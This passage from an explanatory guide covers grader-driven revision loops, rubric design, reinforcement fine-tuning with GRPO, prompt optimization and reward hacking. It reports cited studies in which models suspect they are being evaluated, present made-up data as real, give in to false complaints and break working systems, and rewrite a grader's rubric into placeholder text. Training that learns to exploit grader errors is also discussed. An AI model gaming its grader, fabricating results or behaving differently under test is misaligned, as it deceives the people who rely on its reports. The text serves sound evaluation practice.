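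Each time the shop rejects a version because of its held-back score and tries another, it is tuning against the held-back set too. If the shop does this repeatedly, the held-back scores become less reliable and the set needs new cases.

Public benchmarks have the same problem, because developers can tune their models on any question they can see. Kelly and colleagues therefore published only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Keeping test data secret takes more care when an agent does the tuning, since it may be able to search the files. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent that improves the models has no access to the held-out test data, and a separate agent calculates the scores with a standard program.

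Even a test set that has stayed secret can't show how a model behaves when it doesn't expect a test, and recent models often suspect one. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

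## Letting an agent revise its work until a grader accepts it

Sending drafts back to an agent until a grader passes one suits work that the agent can redo, such as a report or a spreadsheet, but not actions that take effect at once. For example, if the refund agent has already paid £380 for the kettle, a second attempt won't recover the money.

### How outcomes works

Anthropic offers this loop in Claude Managed Agents under the name "outcomes". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced its move from research preview to public beta in May. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer documentation, and a worked example by Nowicki and Bhat (2026), *Outcomes*, the loop has six steps:

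1. The developer sends a task description and a rubric. The agent works from the description, and the grader works from the rubric.
2. The agent does the work and saves its files.
3. The platform starts a grader that runs on the same model as the agent and has the same tools, but has its own context window (the text a model can read at one time). The grader can't see the agent's reasoning.
4. The grader inspects the files and returns a verdict on each criterion, with an explanation of what failed.
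5. If anything failed, the platform passes the explanation to the agent, which revises the work. A fresh grader then checks all of it again.
6. The loop ends when every criterion passes or the agent reaches the cap on rounds, which is three by default and twenty at most.

The loop also stops if somebody interrupts it or if the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because the description calls for a chat reply but the rubric is written for a file. If the loop stops at the cap, the grader rejected the last draft it saw, so software that collects the finished file should check the final result first.

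The grader's feedback is only text in the session, so it does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent that replaces a poor source after a rejection may cite it again in a new session.

### The charging brief

Nowicki and Bhat asked an agent for a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The brief had to cover seven topics and cite at most six sources, each with a short exact quotation. The grader's instructions were to open every link, search the page for the quotation and check that it supported the claim.

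All the rejections came from two topics, demand charges (fees that utilities base on a customer's peak power use) and the finances of a charging company.

| Topic in the task | What the rubric required | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand charges | A figure in dollars per kilowatt, or a share of operating costs | Fail: no figure | Pass |
| Named-operator economics | Net income or loss from the company's latest 10-K or 10-Q, cited to the filing itself | Fail: cited a news article | Fail: cited a press release |

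(A 10-K is the annual report that a US listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, and a 10-Q is the quarterly one.)

The first draft met five of the seven criteria. It discussed demand charges, which arguably satisfied the task, but the rubric required a number. For the second draft, the agent added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found the annual loss of EVgo, a charging company, in an earnings press release on the SEC's website. The release was attached to a filing other than the 10-K, but it would have satisfied a rubric that specified only "an SEC source". The third draft cited the 10-K and passed, 12 minutes and 56 seconds after the start.

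The grader accepted the brief despite two faults it should have caught using the rubric. The rubric says the quoted passage must back the claim, but the quotation supporting EVgo's loss is only the heading of a financial table and contains no loss figure. The filing also covers 2024, although EVgo should have filed several newer reports by the time of the run on 6 May 2026. The rubric's precise wording made the earlier rejections possible, but it didn't ensure that the grader applied every line.

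### Writing criteria that a grader can check

If a rubric says only that the brief should cover demand charges, any paragraph on the subject will do, and the grader can confirm it without opening a source. The first draft passes and the agent never revises anything. Nowicki and Bhat call a grader that approves everything the default failure. Their advice would apply equally to, say, a weekly report on the shop's refunds:

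- **Require evidence.** "The report explains late refunds" is easy to pass. "The report lists every refund paid more than 30 days after delivery, and each order number appears in the payment records" makes the grader look something up.
- **Describe the proof, not the procedure.** If the rubric names a particular command and the grader can't run it, the check may silently never happen.
- **Rule out likely shortcuts.** The charging rubric forbids the grader from accepting copies of a dead web page, because an agent might otherwise replace a broken link with a copy from an unreliable site.
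- **Specify the feedback.** The agent needs to know what failed and what to do about it.
- **List what to ignore.** Otherwise the grader may keep objecting to matters of style.

A team without a rubric can give Claude a good example of the finished work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria.

### A similar feature from LangChain

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a comparable loop called RubricMiddleware, also in beta. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* gives it the same default of three rounds, but the grader works differently:

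| | Anthropic's outcomes | LangChain's RubricMiddleware |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's model | Same as the agent's | Developer's choice, often smaller or cheaper |
| What the grader reads | The finished files | The transcript of the agent's work |
| Grader's tools | Same as the agent's | None unless the developer supplies them |

A grader from another company is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, which favours LangChain's design. But a grader that reads the transcript may accept the agent's account of its own work, as some of the web-agent graders did. In LangChain's example, the grader doesn't have to rely on the transcript because it has a tool that runs tests on the agent's code. For the refund report, the equivalent would be access to the payment records.

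### How much the feedback helps

Anthropic reports that agents using outcomes succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On its internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for slides.

In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were, or who or what judged success. "Up to 10 points" is the best result, and the average could be much lower. The other two figures could be percentage points or relative increases. If 60% of the Word files were good before, an 8.4% rise would bring that to about 68% in the first case and 65% in the second. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the agents it compared had the same amount of time and computing.

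An independent experiment suggests that this last omission matters. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models found datasets, analysed them and wrote short papers. A grader model scored each project on 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. Every model served as both writer and grader, making 49 pairs with three runs each. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, mostly after the first revision.

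Alexander also had the writers revise without feedback, or do everything in one long session with the same total allowance of time and tool calls. The scores below come from the six models other than the writer, usually including the one that had given the feedback:

| Writer | First draft | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
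| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| All seven models | 58% | 65% | 73% | 63% |

About half of the average gain came from revision without feedback. Four of the seven models did nearly as well in one long session as they did with a grader. Haiku 4.5 was the main exception. It often presented made-up data as real, which set its whole score to zero, and it rarely corrected this until a grader pointed it out.

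The choice of grader also mattered. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded, which left their writers with nothing to fix. About half of the score changes in the last round were smaller than the differences between repeated grades of the same work.

The graders also missed serious errors. When Alexander planted a wrong main result in the headline of a good project, its average score fell only from 95% to 92%. Of seven planted faults, only made-up data lowered the score sharply, and Haiku 4.5 gave even that version 100%. A pass mark on the total score would therefore let serious faults through, whereas outcomes requires every criterion to pass.

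### When revision makes the work worse

In Alexander's experiment, 16 of the 147 runs ended with a lower score than they started with. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a score of 99% and one comment to address. It rewrote the discussion section with a command that corrupted some of the formatting, then used up its remaining tool calls on repairs, and its score fell to 89%. Across all runs, 26 of 294 revisions broke a project that had worked before. In 24 of those 26, the writer had run out of time or tool calls, so a team should leave enough of both for a final check.

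Agents that write research reports, which closely resemble the charging brief, have a related problem. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these agents, which made over 90% of the changes that simulated users requested but damaged 16–28% of the content they had previously covered. Even when the feedback named one specific gap, four of the five agents covered less of the full rubric after revising, on all three sets of questions. Better prompts and a separate revising agent didn't solve the problem.

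In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents feedback describing weaknesses in their research, such as missing kinds of evidence. The first revision raised scores by 8 to 15 points. The second was much less reliable, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by another 4 points but lowering GPT-4.1's by 5, because GPT-4.1 no longer met 24% of the criteria it had met before. The agents rewrote the whole report each time, which gave them more chances to lose something than editing one paragraph would have.

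Outcomes gives some protection because a fresh grader rechecks every criterion after each revision, but it can't protect anything the rubric omits. If the charging agent deleted a useful paragraph on maintenance costs while fixing a citation, all seven topics would still pass. A team can save each draft and compare the versions to catch such deletions.

The strongest recent models are good at following simple, correct feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used programs to list every remaining violation of rules such as an exact word count. After up to eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest of the 19 models did so in 17.4%, and in failed runs, models often returned to earlier drafts.

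A model grader's feedback may be wrong, however. Nowicki and Bhat write that an overly strict grader adds an extra round, but the team can also lose a correct draft. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) challenged correct work with mistaken complaints. On one set of code reviews, five Gemini models gave up a correct result in 9% to 28% of cases. The rate fell to almost zero when the agent wrote down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before reading the complaint. Writing the same record afterwards helped very little.

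In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) made false accusations against agents that had no way to check them. One agent removed a working security certificate even though it had recognized that this would disable secure access to the website. The worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence, but a rejection in outcomes automatically starts another round. An agent that keeps a correct draft may get the same rejection again, because the next grader can't see the agent's reasons for keeping it.

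If revisions stop helping, starting over may work better. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it refined its own answers, while a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found little benefit from repeated self-revision after the first pass, and recommends independent attempts or outside checks instead.

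### Why the loop needs a separate final test

Every draft that leaves the loop as a success has passed the grader, so asking the same grader whether the loop worked gives a flattering answer. Suppose half of an agent's drafts are good, and the grader passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. Suppose also that the feedback is useless, so each new draft is no more likely to be good than the first:

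| Drafts allowed | Final drafts the grader passes | Final drafts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 82% |

With three drafts, the pass rate rises by 36 points and the true rate by 25. The loop helps because it discards many bad drafts, but more rounds can't raise the true rate above 82%. Useful feedback would improve these figures, but feedback that led the agent to change the wording without fixing the fault would make them worse, because the grader would then pass more than 20% of bad drafts.

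*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a way to detect when a model is exploiting its grader. One model repeatedly revised essays using another model's scores and comments, while people scored the essays on the same criteria. If the two sets of scores diverge significantly, the model revising the essays is exploiting the grader.

The same caution applies when a team uses grades to improve an agent's instructions, which changes how the agent works in future sessions without training it. In *Autorubric* (2026), one such revision raised the score of an agent that reviewed scientific papers from 0.47 to about 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash provided both the feedback and the final scores. The researchers sampled new reviews for the final scoring, which guards against a lucky draft, but the higher score could still reflect the grader's own preferences.

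*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. A model was rewriting the instructions for a grader that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The grader stopped returning ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions.

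Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule a model grader's approval and withholds a fixed set of cases from the models that propose changes. The tests also include cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. This is one engineer's account, not a controlled comparison, but the precautions are easy to copy. Even one person opening the charging brief's EVgo citation would have found that the quotation contained no loss figure.

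## How reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on a grader's scores

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike feedback on a draft. The team supplies prompts and a grader instead of finished answers for the model to copy, so the method suits tasks where good work is easier to recognize than to write.

### The training cycle

OpenAI describes a cycle that continues until the training data runs out or the team stops it:

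1. The platform takes a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. The grader scores every answer.
4. The platform shifts the weights slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The changed model answers the next batch.

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a fixed set of answers. Here it learns from its own answers, which change as it does.

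OpenAI says only that step 4 uses "policy-gradient updates", a large family of methods. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names one open method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its *DeepSeekMath* paper. OpenAI's method may differ in its details, but GRPO shows how a list of scores can be used to change a model.

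### Comparing an answer with its group

A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. GRPO therefore compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward is the grader's score. Suppose the model answers a difficult refund question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

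| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026). With two correct answers, the sample standard deviation would instead give +1.62 for each correct answer and −0.54 for each incorrect one. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the conventions that affect the estimate.

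The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. So if the model miscounts the days since delivery but still reaches the right decision, the update makes the miscount more likely too.

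GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit for changes beyond a set ratio. If the limit is 20% and a token's old probability was 0.10, raising it above 0.12 adds no credit. Many versions also penalize the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This problem is common with pass/fail grading, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) is devoted to it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on the author's own training runs, lists the spread of scores within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

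Small differences in score can also cause trouble, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if seven answers had been wrong and one right. A model grader's scores can easily vary by more than 0.01 between runs, so the update may reinforce an answer that scored higher by chance. A rubric with a few clearly separated scores reduces this risk.

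OpenAI's guide summarizes the method as "sampling many answers and choosing the best ones", but GRPO also learns from the bad answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on the answers that passed. On counting problems, GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher, depending on the training prompts. Part of that lead came from sampling new answers as the model changed, since repeating the simpler method three times recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The study used one small model and one kind of synthetic problem, so the gap could be quite different for a refund agent.

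### When the method works

OpenAI lists several conditions for using reinforcement fine-tuning, and most of them follow from the formula. The model must already succeed sometimes, and it must have room to improve. Otherwise, nearly all its groups would contain only failures or only successes. If each answer has the same chance of being right, the share of groups that contain both is:

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of 8 with both right and wrong answers |
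|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 100% | 0% |

AWS similarly recommends supervised fine-tuning first if rewards are consistently 0%, and says that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they are above 95%. *Prompt replay* (2026) identifies a 50% pass rate as giving the strongest training signal. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), filter out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

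*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) gives another reason for requiring some initial success. In its idealized account, training reweights the answers the model could already produce. With pass/fail rewards, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. A factor of 9 would raise a success rate from 10% to 50%, or from 1% to about 8%, but would leave 0% at 0%. In practice, a model that fails one question may still improve on it by training on easier, related ones, so a few impossible prompts do little harm beyond wasting computing time.

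Partial credit can restore a training signal when every answer is wrong, but the model will learn whatever earns the credit. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct count, up to 0.1 for the right answer format, and a penalty for using more than five reasoning steps. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the model learns to format its answers properly and use no more than five reasoning steps, which may help later but doesn't improve its counting.

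Experts must also agree on the right answers, so the shop has to settle any unclear policy before training. Suppose its policy doesn't say whether "damaged goods" includes a kettle the customer dropped, and staff approve refunds in half of these cases and refuse them in the rest. If the shop uses their decisions as reference answers, refunds get a positive advantage in half the groups and a negative one in the other half. The updates largely cancel out, unless the model learns accidental details of each case, such as the customer's name.

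Finally, answers should be hard to guess. A model that picks "refund" or "refuse" at random gets about four out of eight answers right. The correct guesses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, even though the reasoning was equally poor in both.

### How many examples

Reinforcement fine-tuning can work with fairly little data. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and AWS suggests starting with 100 to 200. The model generates new answers each time training returns to an example, so 100 examples with eight answers each provide 800 graded attempts per pass.

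Bauer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems in counting, graphs and spatial reasoning. They rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other models solved it. Sets that mixed easy, medium and hard problems were up to five times as sample-efficient as sets of easy ones. *Is it RL or Data?* used the same kind of counting problem with a related model, and its evidence on whether mixed difficulty helped GRPO was inconclusive. To judge difficulty without other models, a team can run its own model several times on each candidate prompt and favour the prompts it sometimes gets right.

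### Training on whole agent runs

Sampling a single answer to a refund question takes seconds, but for an agent that uses tools, each sample is a complete run. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a standard setup in which the model goes through several rounds of reasoning, tool calls and results, gives a final answer, and receives one reward, 1 or 0, for the whole run.

As in testing, each run needs a clean copy of the order database and a payment system that can't pay out real money, but the shop now needs eight of these set-ups for every prompt.

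Deciding which steps deserve the credit is harder. Suppose eight runs of the kettle case all begin with the same order look-up. Two then refund £38, and six refund £380. The look-up gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. This is reasonable, since a step that every run shares can't explain why some succeeded. But if one of the successful runs also searched the voucher records unnecessarily, that search gets +1.73 as well.

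Over many groups, pointless searches will turn up in failed runs too, and the accidental credit will tend to average out. Longer runs need more samples for this because they have more steps that can coincide with success. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the opposite case, where one wrong tool call at the third turn causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a final reward can rank a successful run above a failed one, but it can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same run.

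One remedy is to score each step. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that normalizes the step scores and sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores from that step to the end. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The bad second step gets a negative advantage even though the other two steps are good. This requires a grader that judges steps reliably, but models have often failed to identify the step that caused a failure.

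Other methods infer each step's credit from the final results. They might compare only runs that reached the same point, such as those in which the agent had just read the kettle's price, and check which next action most often led to success. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews several such methods and notes that researchers still judge them mainly by final success. A higher success rate is weak evidence that a method credited the right steps.

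### Published gains

Companies advertise large gains that are hard to interpret. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) reports an average accuracy gain of 66% over base models. The Bedrock user guide says "up to 66% on average", so it is unclear whether 66% is the average or the best result. The guide doesn't give the tasks, starting accuracies or test sizes. A rise from 30% to 50% and a rise from 3% to 5% are both relative gains of about 67%, but only the first would make an agent noticeably more useful.

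Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*, a news report, repeats a claim by early testers of OpenAI's service that training improved performance by 40% over standard models. This figure has the same ambiguity, and testers with disappointing results have less reason to publicize them.

Research papers give better baselines and often smaller gains. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on six tasks, using 24,000 runs for each. The average score rose from 45.2% to 48.9%. Changes on individual tasks ranged from a 1-point loss on instruction following to a 10.7-point gain on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition. It has only 30 problems, so that gain means about three more solved.

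Scores in a training log can also look more precise than they are. In OpenAI's sample log, the model scores 0.675 on the validation set, the cases the platform uses to check progress. The grader's token counts in the same log imply that it graded only 20 answers, so the margin of error could be as much as 0.21 either way. Verma reports that one comparison based on 36 test samples produced a different ranking when the test grew to 500.

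Choosing a version of the model by its validation score can inflate the result further, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. OpenAI keeps the three versions that score highest. As with prompts, the final score should come from held-back cases, and preferably from a grader that the training didn't use.

Even a real gain in score may not come from better decisions. Suppose the refund agent often writes "£38" where the grader expects a plain number. Training could fix this within a few steps and raise the score a lot, but so could one line in the prompt. The fairest test is therefore to compare the trained model with the original model using an improved prompt, and with newer models without fine-tuning.

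### Optimizing the prompt instead

A program can improve the prompt automatically, using the same test cases and grader. GEPA, the method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. The agent runs on a few training cases with its current prompt.
2. A second model reads the traces, the scores and any written feedback, then rewrites the prompt.
3. The agent runs on the same cases again. If its average score rises, GEPA tests the new prompt on a validation set and adds it to a pool.
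4. GEPA picks the next prompt to improve from those that do best on at least one validation case, which keeps it from refining a single idea until the budget runs out.
5. When the budget is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The weights never change. On the six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO everywhere except on AIME-2025:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO (24,000 runs) | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
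|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025, mathematics | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |

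The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Over their full budgets, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

Two features of the comparison favoured GEPA. The starting prompts were bare, so better instructions could help a lot. One read only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA could also use written feedback, such as an error message, while GRPO got only a number. Both advantages are realistic, since many teams start with a bare prompt and many graders write explanations. But a team that has already spent weeks on its prompt should expect less benefit from GEPA.

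Later tests of GEPA had more mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 mathematics problems. The gain was statistically significant but came from a single optimization run. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the base model when the training set mixed different kinds of reasoning problems, and its prompts tended to overfit to particular cases.

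Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In two of the three, no prompt fully matched the trained model's score. But training needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as GEPA, and people could read and edit the prompts. If a prompt from GEPA led the refund agent to promise refunds it hadn't made, the shop could probably find the instruction and delete it, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

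Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, now write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from training. They alternate between the two methods and estimate the score at which each approach would level off:

| Task | Training alone | Training and prompt optimization |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIO, predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Polaris, mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
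| HoVer-hard, checking claims | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These figures come from curves fitted to the results, not from final measurements. The combined method also reached the best score of training alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps, and it left the model better able to learn a new task. After training on mathematics alone, the model learned almost nothing when Tiwari and colleagues then trained it on checking claims, while a model trained with the combined method learned about as well as an untrained one.

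*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that optimizing the prompt and training the weights works better than doing either alone, and it optimizes the prompt first. That order also makes sense because prompt optimization is relatively cheap, works on models that customers can't train, and may solve the problem by itself. If it doesn't, the shop has a stronger baseline for judging the training.

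A good prompt can also still work on a different model. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, unchanged, with GPT-4.1 mini, and its average score rose by 9 points. Fine-tuning can't be transferred to a new base model this way, so the team has to train again when the provider retires the old one.

### Who offers the service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until 6 January 2027, but o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI suggests replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra, which its reinforcement fine-tuning guide doesn't list as trainable, so customers who switch lose whatever the training had added.

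In mid-2026, Microsoft's Foundry offered reinforcement fine-tuning for two models, o4-mini, which was generally available, and GPT-5, which was by invitation only. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates, so OpenAI's shutdown of o4-mini doesn't by itself end training on Foundry, but a team should check the date before it starts. Microsoft can also retire the graders. In April, Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as graders for training, and its retirement schedule gives 14 October 2026 as the end date for all three. Replacing the grader changes the reward, so scores from before and after the switch aren't comparable. Foundry pauses each job when training and grading have cost $5,000, but sets no further limit if the customer resumes it.

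Microsoft describes a version of GPT-5 training for agents in which the model calls the customer's tools while it reasons. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon Nova* presents Nova Forge, Amazon's equivalent, as the option for agents that work over several turns.

Amazon has moved furthest towards open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. By August 2026, Bedrock could train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as well as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. SageMaker AI, Amazon's broader machine-learning service, added 12 more open-weight models in March, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). They range from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to gpt-oss-120b. Independent services also exist, such as Tinker, which Biddulph and Carroll used for their training runs.

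If a provider closes its training service, the shop can train the same open-weight base model elsewhere, provided it has kept its prompts, test cases and grader.

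## How training comes to exploit the grader's errors

In the earlier example, a refund agent's true success rate is 70%. Its grader passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, so the measured rate is 69%. Suppose the shop then trains the agent on the grader's scores, and afterwards 70 replies in 100 are still good but the grader passes 50% of the bad ones. It now passes 63 good replies and 15 bad ones, so the measured rate rises to 78%.

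The score has risen by nine points, although the agent is no better. Correcting for the grader's old error rates would raise it further, to 83%. A score can also rise while the agent gets worse:

| | True success rate | Bad replies the grader passes | Measured pass rate | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 69% | 9% |
| After training, same quality | 70% | 50% | 78% | 19% |
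| After training, lower quality | 60% | 80% | 86% | 37% |

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the intended task. It doesn't require any intention to cheat.

### Why the false-accept rate rises

Training can raise a grader's false-accept rate without any change to the grader, because the agent's bad replies change. Suppose the grader passes every bad reply that contains "your refund is on its way" and rejects all other bad replies. Before training, one bad reply in five contains the phrase, so the false-accept rate is 20%. Training rewards the phrase, so the agent uses it more often. Once half of the bad replies contain it, the rate is 50%.

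The training update treats a false accept, meaning a wrong answer that the grader passes, like a correct answer. Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times, and the grader passes two correct answers and one wrong one. GRPO, a training method that compares each answer with its group, gives all three an advantage of +1.29 and the five rejected answers −0.77. On a harder prompt, where all eight answers are wrong, a single false accept gets +2.65 and is the only answer that the update makes more likely. The grader's errors therefore have the most influence on prompts the model can't yet solve.

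Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If the grader passed 20% of bad replies at random, a bad reply would score 0.2 on average and a good one 0.9, so training would still favour good replies. But a bad reply containing a phrase the grader always accepts scores 1, so training favours it over the average good reply.

Researchers disagree about how much grader error is tolerable in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites recent work arguing that noisy graders may be acceptable, and other work showing that systematic errors affect training in ways the error rate doesn't predict. Its own experiments compare training on an exact check with training on graders that are too lenient. One lenient grader reduced the model's true reward in every replication run, significantly in most, and a different lenient grader did more damage.

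### Training on a rubric with a weak grader

A team that trains on a rubric rarely knows the true success rate, so it needs a better grader to estimate that rate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same criteria, but the researchers did not use its grades for training.

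Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
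| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements on the medical answers were false accepts, but at the first measurement 39% of its new credits were already wrong. Part of that 39% is probably noise, since an inconsistent grader will sometimes credit a criterion for the first time by chance. The later rise to 65% is better evidence that the model was learning the grader's mistakes. For larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits started near the same level and rose by about 25 points.

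Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even as the scores the weak grader gave kept rising. With the strong grader, its HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

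Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the curves would vary between runs. Another limitation is that the panel consists of models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. A credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject the criterion, so the shares of wrong credits are conservative.

The false accepts were mostly of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers, which are easy to picture in a refund agent:

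- The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. The reply must state the amount and the payment date, but it states only the amount.
- The answer never makes the required statement and the grader infers it. The reply says "all sorted", and the grader takes this to mean that the payment went through.
- The answer is on the right topic but not specific enough. The reply mentions the returns policy, and the grader accepts it as an explanation of the 30-day limit.

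The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria before training would address the first kind with either grader.

### When the rubric omits what matters

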